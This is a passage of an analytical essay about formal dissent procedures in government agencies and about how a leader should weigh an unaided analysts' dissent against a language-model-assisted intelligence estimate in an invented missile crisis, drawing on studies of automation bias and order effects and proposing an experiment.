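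The NRC created its procedure for *differing professional opinions* in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. The directive behind it, NRC (2023), lets employees and contractors challenge an established position on a technical, legal or policy matter, and the agency can pay a contractor to prepare the case. A panel of staff who know the subject reviews the submission. A senior manager then gives the dissenter a decision with reasons, assigns any follow-up work and sets deadlines for it. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The directive forbids reprisals, which the inspector general can investigate, and tells managers to consider rewarding dissenters whose objections prove valuable.

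The 2023 directive aimed for a decision within 135 business days and an appeal within another 77. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that on 6 March 2026 the agency cut the target for a decision to between 11 and 21 business days. It now ranks disputes by their importance to safety, and the staff who handle one must work on nothing else. Two trials of a separate procedure, for objecting to a position that staff are still reviewing, took 7.5 business days on average, compared with 59 historically. Although there were only two trials, they suggest that much of the old delay came from reviewers fitting the work around their other duties.

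The table shows what each set of rules guarantees at the four stages. Where it lists no guarantee, a route can still work, since a leader can read and act on anything she likes.

| Route | Delivered | Read | Weighed | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE dissent box | With the estimate, if an agency backs it | No guarantee | No reply required | No guarantee |
| ICD 203 (analytic standards) | Analysts should tell readers of significant differences | No guarantee | Analysts should consider the difference | No guarantee |
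| 2004 law on alternative analysis | No recipient outside the agencies | No guarantee | Agencies examine alternatives "as appropriate" | No guarantee |
| CIA Red Cell | To senior officials, by practice | No guarantee | No known duty to reply | No guarantee |
| Israeli devil's-advocate office | Directly to leaders, by practice | No guarantee | No known duty to reply | No guarantee |
| Dissent Channel | To the secretary of state and others at once | Policy Planning must read it to answer it | Reply normally in 30–60 working days | No guarantee |
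| NRC procedure | To a senior manager | A panel must study it | Reasoned decision, target 11–21 business days | Manager assigns follow-up work with dates |

The NRC's guarantees go furthest partly because the official who receives the dissent can change the decision. A head of government has that power too but can't spend days on a single objection.

### Dissent that people hold and dissent that people perform

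McCone and INR argued against the majority because they disagreed with it, while the Red Cell and the Israeli office do so because it is their job. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this difference matters in two studies published in 2001. Small groups discussed a decision while one member took a minority position, either out of conviction or in the announced role of devil's advocate. In one study, the sincere dissenter led people to come up with more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate did, including one who was known to believe the position she had been told to argue. In the other study, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for the view they already had.

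Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues got a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who resemble a leader's staff more than students do. Participants worked in groups of three and chose what further information to read about a decision. Groups whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for supporting information than groups that used a devil's advocate. But assigned dissent is often better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy tended to produce better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation. None of these studies involved a head of government. The respect that Israeli analysts reportedly have for their devil's advocates might also make up for some of the weakness of assigned dissent.

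Letting the cell agree also makes its answer statistically informative. Suppose, using invented rates, that a cell free to reach either answer dissents 15 percent of the time when an attack is coming and 60 percent of the time when none is. The leader starts at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an attack. A dissent is four times as likely if no attack is coming, so it should reduce her odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The cell agrees 85 percent of the time when an attack is coming and 40 percent when none is, so agreement should raise her odds to 8.5 to 1, or about 89 percent. If the cell is ordered always to oppose the estimate, its dissent is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 80 percent unless its reasons persuade her, so she would be right to ignore it if she had time to read only the first line.

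Leaders can also treat genuine dissent as a role someone is playing. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalating the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who served in the government at the time, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues had made him their in-house devil's advocate. They could listen to him regularly, feel that they had heard the other side and go on as before. Calling an unaided cell a "red team" invites leaders to treat its dissent the same way, even if its analysts are sincere.

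### Getting there by the third hour

In the invented crisis, an acknowledgement that takes two working days could arrive after the attack. The cell needs a faster route, and the three obvious candidates are a written annex, a direct line to one named official, and a dissenter in the room.

A written annex is the easiest to set up, because it follows the model of the NIE. It keeps the dissent attached to the estimate and leaves a record for later inquiries. But the cell's note would miss the first edition, and the leader may have decided by the next one. An annex would work better in a long crisis with a new report every few hours. ICD 203 already requires recurring crisis reports to note changes in judgment, and each report could also include the cell's latest view.

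A direct line would send the cell's note to one official chosen beforehand, such as the national security adviser. The rules could require that official to raise it with the leader before the leader approves any order that depends on the disputed judgment, and to send the cell a short written answer within the hour. No existing route does this. The weakness is that the route depends on one person, who may be as committed to the majority view as anyone else. The Dissent Channel copies each message to several officials, and a crisis line could similarly have a second recipient from another department.

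If the dissenter is in the room, the leader can ask her about the missing vehicles and get an immediate answer. She can also learn that a second column carried them and withdraw her objection. Because speaking time is limited, the assisted estimate also benefits less from containing more material. But the dissenter needs an invitation, and a mid-level analyst may find it hard to contradict a defence minister in front of the cabinet. She also hears everyone else's view before she speaks, so what she says is less independent than her note. Her colleagues should therefore finish the note before she goes in, and the leader should receive it even if she isn't invited.

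Of the three routes, the direct line helps most with delivering dissent because it doesn't depend on the estimate's timetable or on someone remembering to invite the cell. It could also get the dissenter into the meeting.

### Objections to a direct line

The agencies have good reason to object to being bypassed, because coordination catches errors. In 2002 a small group under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, briefed White House officials on supposed ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda, presenting conclusions that the intelligence agencies did not share. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2007 that such activities had been lawful but inappropriate, partly because the briefings did not make the disagreement clear. A direct line to a leader can carry bad analysis as quickly as good, especially if the bad analysis is what she wants to hear. Sending the cell's note to the people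 who wrote the estimate at the same time as it goes to the named official would reduce this danger. They could correct a factual mistake within minutes but could not hold up the note.

Leaks are a harder problem. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* notes that a newspaper suggested in 1971 that the State Department had designed its channel to curb leaks. Yet The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* describes a growing trend of dissenters leaking their own messages, and one message on Syria had 51 signatories. Fewer people could leak a note from six people to two officials, but a leak could do more damage in a crisis. If the neighbouring state learned that the leader's own analysts doubted an attack, it might take her warnings less seriously. That risk is a reason to keep the distribution small, and it applies to the estimate too.

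Leaders may also ignore a cell that dissents too often. Existing formal channels, by contrast, carry little dissent. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2023), the State Department's Dissent Channel averaged almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The NRC's staff use theirs about ten times a year or less. The Foreign Service Journal argues that most dissent in the State Department happens in ordinary memos and meetings, as it should. A standing cell that answers every question in a crisis would dissent far more often than these channels do. Suppose it dissented 60 percent of the time when an attack was coming and 90 percent when none was. Its dissent should then lower a leader's estimate of the chance of attack only from 80 to about 73 percent. She would be right to take it less seriously, so the cell has to earn attention by agreeing when the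 evidence supports the majority.

Finally, laws and directives bind agencies but cannot make a president weigh a document. A 2013 study for the NRC, which POGO cites, considered leadership commitment arguably the most important condition for an effective dissent procedure. POGO adds that leaders who welcome dissent have less need of special channels, because people can safely disagree with them in ordinary ways. The channels are therefore least effective under the leaders who need them most. A duty to reply still helps somewhat, because it creates a record that the leader's staff received the objection and of how they answered it. It may also help a leader who wants to hear dissent but whose staff would rather not bring it.

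### The tubes dissent on two better routes

The Dissent Channel has the strongest rules for delivering dissent, and the NRC procedure has the strongest rules for weighing it. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists could use neither in 2001, so what follows is a hypothetical in which the intelligence agencies had copied both.

The specialists objected on 11 April 2001, but the CIA's director did not learn of the dispute until September 2002. Under the Dissent Channel's rules, he would have received their objection almost immediately. Energy would have had a substantive answer within sixty working days, which would have ended in early July 2001, more than a year before the estimate. The rules would have done less to ensure that the objection was properly weighed, because the director's staff would probably have asked the CIA's own analysts, who were sure the tubes were rotors, to draft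 the reply.

The NRC procedure would have sent the dispute over the tubes to a panel. Even under the old target of 135 business days, a decision would have been due in late October 2001, and an immediate appeal would have ended by about mid-February 2002. A competent panel would have asked for the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, and it would have had to explain its decision in writing. The government's existing committee of nuclear experts, which met only once on the tubes, had no such deadline and was not required to reach a decision.

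The NRC procedure would have had the best chance of repairing the weighing stage, but it could still have failed. If the CIA had chosen the panel, or if the panel had trusted the Army's rocket analysts, it could have reached the wrong answer and given it more authority. Even if the panel had ruled for Energy, Energy would still have agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and INR would still have been alone on that question.

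Neither route would have made leaders act on the result, just as Powell kept some claims that INR's memos disputed. But a decision by February 2002, at a time when officials had less public commitment to defend, would have come six months before Cheney's August speech. In the invented crisis, the equivalent would be an answer about the missing vehicles before the leader speaks to her ally.

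## Setting the dissent beside the assisted estimate

Suppose the direct line works, and in the third hour the leader has both the cell's note and the model-assisted estimate. The closest published test of this situation is Lu, Wang and Yin's *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), in which 428 online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's answers, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw the answer of another worker, who had judged the review without the model.

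Participants who saw this second opinion followed the model less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right. They took longer, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They moved furthest from the model when the other workers disagreed with it most, although those workers were poor advisers. The workers matched the model on only 30 percent of the reviews. Even if they were right every time they agreed with the model and every time it was wrong, they would have been right on 55 percent of the reviews, little better than chance.

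The participants gave the dissent weight without working out whether it deserved any. The presentation should therefore help the leader tell a strong dissent from a weak one, because giving every dissent more weight would not improve her decisions.

### What goes on the page

A common template, with the same headings in the same order and at the same length, removes most of the difference in volume between the dissent and the assisted estimate. Readers seem more likely to mistake volume for accuracy than any other kind of polish. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend consistent design for automated systems, partly because interfaces have misled even highly trained pilots. Their evidence concerns cockpits, and nobody seems to have tested templates on intelligence assessments.

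Equal space may also suggest equal merit. If the cell deserves a weight of about 0.3, a leader who weights the two views equally because their columns are the same size gives it too much. A tally of supporters could lead her to give it too little. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of online discussions in which readers conformed more to the majority when they saw what share of commenters agreed. A line like "five agencies concur" would probably have a similar effect, even if all five used the same model.

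A short table of the facts in dispute is probably the most useful item. Explanations of AI advice often fail because they are hard to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A leader can't check several hundred reports, but she can ask one officer whether the vehicles with the spare missiles have left. In the aluminum tubes case, a chart with a column for Iraq's own rocket would have shown readers that the dimensions were identical.

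The leader should see these facts before either side's conclusion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that only help people test hypotheses. People who got recommendations needed less evidence before answering yes, although they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A leader who first sees an estimate of 80 percent may likewise need less evidence to conclude that an attack is coming.

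Whoever chooses the table's rows has a lot of influence, so each side should be able to enter two facts that the other can't remove. A list of questions for the leader to ask would be a poor substitute. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people given AI-generated guidelines for checking a chatbot's answers were no better at judging those answers than people without guidelines, and they did worse in the first round.

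Both sides should give a percentage for the same event in the same period. Officials who read percentages have been, if anything, more cautious than those who read words. Each side should also say what its percentage would be if the other were right about the disputed fact, so the leader can see how much of the disagreement depends on that fact.

A track record would help a leader decide how much weight to give each side, but a new cell won't have one. Suppose it has made nine forecasts of 30 percent and is perfectly calibrated, meaning that such events happen 30 percent of the time. The share that came true would still typically differ from 30 percent by about 15 percentage points, by chance. Reducing that gap to 5 points takes about 84 forecasts. For years, the cell's entry would have to be "too few to judge", and readers might wrongly take that as a bad record.

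Labeling how each document was made probably won't win the cell much attention. In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI rather than from people, and the opinion had much the same effect. The label is still useful because it can show the leader which documents were drafted with the same model. "Drafted with the same model as the other four agencies' papers" would help her more than "AI-assisted".

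### Editing the cell's prose

A language model could fix the cell's cramped, repetitive note in seconds, but it might also change what the note means. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and feedback. The models changed the essays much more than the students had, even when told to correct only the grammar.

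One student had written that because the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. One of these grammar edits removed the "perhaps" and changed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's argument. In an intelligence assessment, removing a "perhaps" changes the analysts' stated confidence, and reversing a comparison could make an exercise look like an attack.

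These results may overstate the danger. The models were small and fast, and the expert feedback often concerned content, so a model told to correct only grammar had conflicting instructions. The main measure of meaning, the distance between numerical representations of two texts, may also reflect changes in style. But different models moved the essays in the same direction, so the cell might not avoid the problem by using a different model from the agencies'.

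The cell's judgment could stay just as independent if a model edited the dissent, because the analysts can settle on 30 percent before any editing. But the editing would weaken their claim to independence. An official who dislikes the dissent could point out that a model had worked on it too, and the cell would have to show exactly what the model changed.

A human editor is a better choice if one is available. Human editors also alter meaning, but they can ask the analysts what a sentence was meant to say. The editor should not have read the assisted estimate, or she may bring in its wording and assumptions. The editing would take perhaps twenty minutes of the cell's three hours.

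A compromise would let a model point out errors, such as the repeated paragraph, without rewriting anything. Abdulhai and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with 100 people who wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Those who had a model write much of the text took a neutral position 69 percent more often than people without one. Those who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start. The compromise would also mean that the cell could no longer say it had used no AI.

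It may be simplest to make the estimate plainer instead of polishing the dissent. Each side would write half a page of short sentences with one claim each and attach its full document. The estimate would lose the map from its front page, a real drawback if the launchers' positions matter, but half a page leaves hardly any prose to edit.

### A half-page for the invented crisis

The leader could receive the following page at 22:00 on the first evening. Details not in the earlier account are also invented.

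**Will the neighbouring state launch missiles at us within 48 hours?**

| | Model-assisted estimate | Unaided cell |
|---|---|---|
| Have the vehicles with spare missiles left their depots? | Probably, but nobody has seen them | Probably not |
| Chance of attack if they have | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of attack if they have not | 55% | 20% |
| **Chance of attack on present evidence** | **80%** | **30%** |
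| Main reason | The launchers left together at night and military radio traffic has risen | The launchers also left without these vehicles in an exercise two years ago |
| How made | A language model sorted several hundred reports and wrote the draft, and senior officials checked it | Six analysts read about 60 reports and used no AI |
| Record | 31 of 40 earlier forecasts of about 80% came true | 9 earlier forecasts, too few to judge |

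**Next check:** a satellite passes over the depots at 23:40, with an answer by 00:30.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the vehicles have left. The estimate's figures imply about a 71 percent chance that they have, since 0.71 × 90 + 0.29 × 55 is about 80, while the cell's figures imply a 20 percent chance. The leader can find out from the satellite in two and a half hours. The answer would narrow the gap from 50 points to 20 if the vehicles have left, or to 35 if they have not. McCone's doubts about Cuba also led to a decision because a flight could test them.

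When a dispute is new, the two sides may not be able to fill in the conditional rows quickly. If they can't, those rows should stay blank, because a hurried guess would look as reliable as the other entries.

### Which document the leader reads first

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of order on 278 people in the United States, who rated four products as possible purchases for a friend. Everyone first saw the product's description. Half then read an AI-written summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and half read the reviews first. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The customer reviews moved people about equally in either position.

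Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. Similarly, a leader who believes she trusts the cell's analysts more could still be relying on the estimate she read first.

The experiment is encouraging for a cell whose note arrives late. When the two sources conflicted, reading the reviews changed people's attitudes in about 78 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for the AI summary. But readers had good reason to prefer the reviews, because the summary was supposed to condense them. The estimate is not a summary of the cell's note, so leaders lack that reason to prefer the note. The experiment's task, choosing a dog leash for a friend, also put little pressure on participants.

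Time pressure seems to increase the influence of an AI's estimate on people's judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Two weeks later the specialists repeated the task with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew when time was short. The AI made the specialists more accurate overall, but in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, a specialist who had given a correct answer alone gave a wrong one after bad advice from the AI.

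Bringing in the AI later may help. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On one measure, using the AI at the end as a quality check improved their performance roughly four times as much as using it from the start. They preferred using it from the start, partly because it made the work faster. Leaders would probably prefer this too.

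### Making the leader commit, wait or explain

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt quick judgments. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. One group chose an answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only on request. The simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient in 75 percent of the pictures.

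When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation right away picked its wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people with one of the forcing measures. People with the measures identified the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent without them. People with no AI identified it 49 percent of the time, so the measures recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the measures did not make people more accurate. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

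Other studies are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such measures made automation bias worse, and notes that doctors can become numb to frequent alerts. Leaders could get used to prompts in the same way.

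The quickest measure is to have the leader record her own first judgment. She would read one page of facts, without anyone's conclusion, and write down how likely she thinks an attack is, which could take five minutes. If she writes down 50 percent and gives the documents the same weights as in the earlier example, 0.3 for the estimate and 0.2 for the cell's note, she ends at about 53 percent if she reads the estimate first and 56 percent if she reads the note first. When she had no first judgment of her own, the order moved her answer by 30 points.

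But a judgment can also become harder to change once it is recorded. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 cases in which 27 participants had first disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, after allowing for which answer was right. A leader who writes "95 percent" in the first hour may defend it against both the cell and the estimate. She may also worry that her written judgment will leak, so a private range such as "40 to 60" would be easier to write down and later abandon.

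Her first judgment may not be much use either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and their answers are then combined. This worked better than showing people the AI's advice, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin toss. A leader judging whether missiles will fly may not be much more accurate than that. The cell would then be a better source of independent human judgment, and an adviser could combine its figure with the estimate's before she sees either. That would protect her from order effects but also hide the disagreement from her, unless she received the half-page too.

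Holding the assisted estimate until the cell has finished would prevent either assessment from reaching the head of government first. In the invented crisis, this would delay the estimate by two hours. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of coming within 48 hours and is equally likely at any moment in that period, the chance that it comes during those two hours is 0.8 × 2 ÷ 48, or about 3 percent. That is a lot to risk if she would otherwise spend the time moving people into shelters. The danger could also be greatest in the first hours. And a number like 80 percent is hard to keep from a worried head of government, because she will telephone her intelligence chief and ask.

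A better arrangement would be to send the facts at once, with any warning needed for defensive steps, and hold back only the conclusions. Within the first hour, the cell could send two sentences giving its figure and the point about the vehicles, then send its reasoning later. The estimate would then wait for minutes instead of hours. The early figure would be rougher than the final one, and the cell might have to change it publicly, which would embarrass its analysts a little.

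Requiring a written reason for rejecting the dissent adds work at the worst moment. Under the direct-line rule, a national security adviser would already owe the cell a short answer, and here the leader would approve the reason herself. The reason should address the disputed fact. "I follow the agencies' overall judgment" would not address the vehicles, and it would resemble the explanation Powell's spokesman gave for Powell's UN speech. "The vehicles left an hour later in a second column" would show that someone had weighed the cell's evidence.

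The rule should apply rarely, so that it doesn't become a form that aides fill in without thinking. It could cover only orders that are hard to reverse, and only when one side's figure is above the level at which the leader would act and the other's is below it. If her threshold for a first strike were 75 percent, she would have to write a reason before ordering one. She could skip it for a defensive alert that she would order even at a 30 percent chance. No study cited here tested written reasons from leaders, so the case for the rule rests on the weaker evidence about forcing measures in general.

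### An experiment that would test the question

Researchers could test much of the argument without waiting for a real crisis. They could ask national security officials to play the leader in a written scenario like the invented one. Each official would read a page of facts, then an estimate that puts the chance of attack at 80 percent, and write down their own figure. After reading a dissent that puts the chance at 30 percent, they would give a final figure. The researchers could use the officials' two figures to calculate the weight of advice.

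The researchers would randomly vary two features of the estimate. Half the officials would get a polished four-page version with a map and a table, and half would get a half-page with the same conclusion and main evidence. Separately, half would read that a language model had helped write the estimate, and half that analysts had written it alone. All the officials would read the same dissent. The researchers could then tell whether officials discounted the dissent because of the estimate's polish, its label or both. The polished version is also longer, so the study couldn't separate the effect of polish from that of length, but researchers would need to do that only if the combination had an effect.

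Giving the dissent less weight would not by itself be a mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes appropriate reliance to be the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The same idea applies to dissents, so some officials should get a version in which the cell has the evidence about the vehicles, and others a version in which it has only a hunch. Officials who heed the dissent will give the first version clearly more weight than the second. Polish does the most harm if it shrinks that difference in weight.

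The number of participants depends on the size of the effect worth detecting. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way toward advice on average, and a study of family doctors who gave an AI's cancer-risk advice a weight of about 0.54. Suppose officials give the dissent a weight of 0.40 against a plain estimate and 0.30 against a polished one, and that weights vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the invented crisis, that would leave them at 60 percent instead of 65. The usual formula gives the number needed in each of the two groups:

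n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 141

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent if polish makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent *power*, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The standard deviation is a guess, and if it were 0.4, each group would need about 251 people.

Polish and the AI label make four combinations, so 141 people in each would come to 564. About 282 in total is enough to measure only the separate effects of polish and the label, because each person counts in both comparisons. Testing whether polish matters more when the label mentions AI would take about 1,130 people, if that difference is also 0.10. Testing whether polish shrinks the gap between strong and weak dissents would take about as many.

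Recruiting 564 officials would be difficult. For the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets, offered a tiny course bonus for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and got 236 responses. At that rate, 564 participants would take about 1,265 invitations, and working officials are busier than cadets. Having each person judge four crises instead of one would cut the required number to about 268 if a person's weights in different crises correlated at 0.3, but participants might notice the pattern.

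Asking officials for a figure after the first document could also change the result by making them commit to a view. An extra group should therefore give only a final figure, which the researchers could compare with the others' average. Another group should read the dissent first, since the earlier examples suggest that order matters more than polish or labels.

Officials in an experiment know that no missiles are coming and have made no promises to allies, so the experiment would probably miss the effect of commitment, which the historical cases suggest is the strongest. It could still show whether polish and labels add much to the handicap that commitment creates for dissent. With 141 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error around the measured difference would be about 0.07, so if the researchers measured no difference, they could rule out a loss of weight as large as 0.10.
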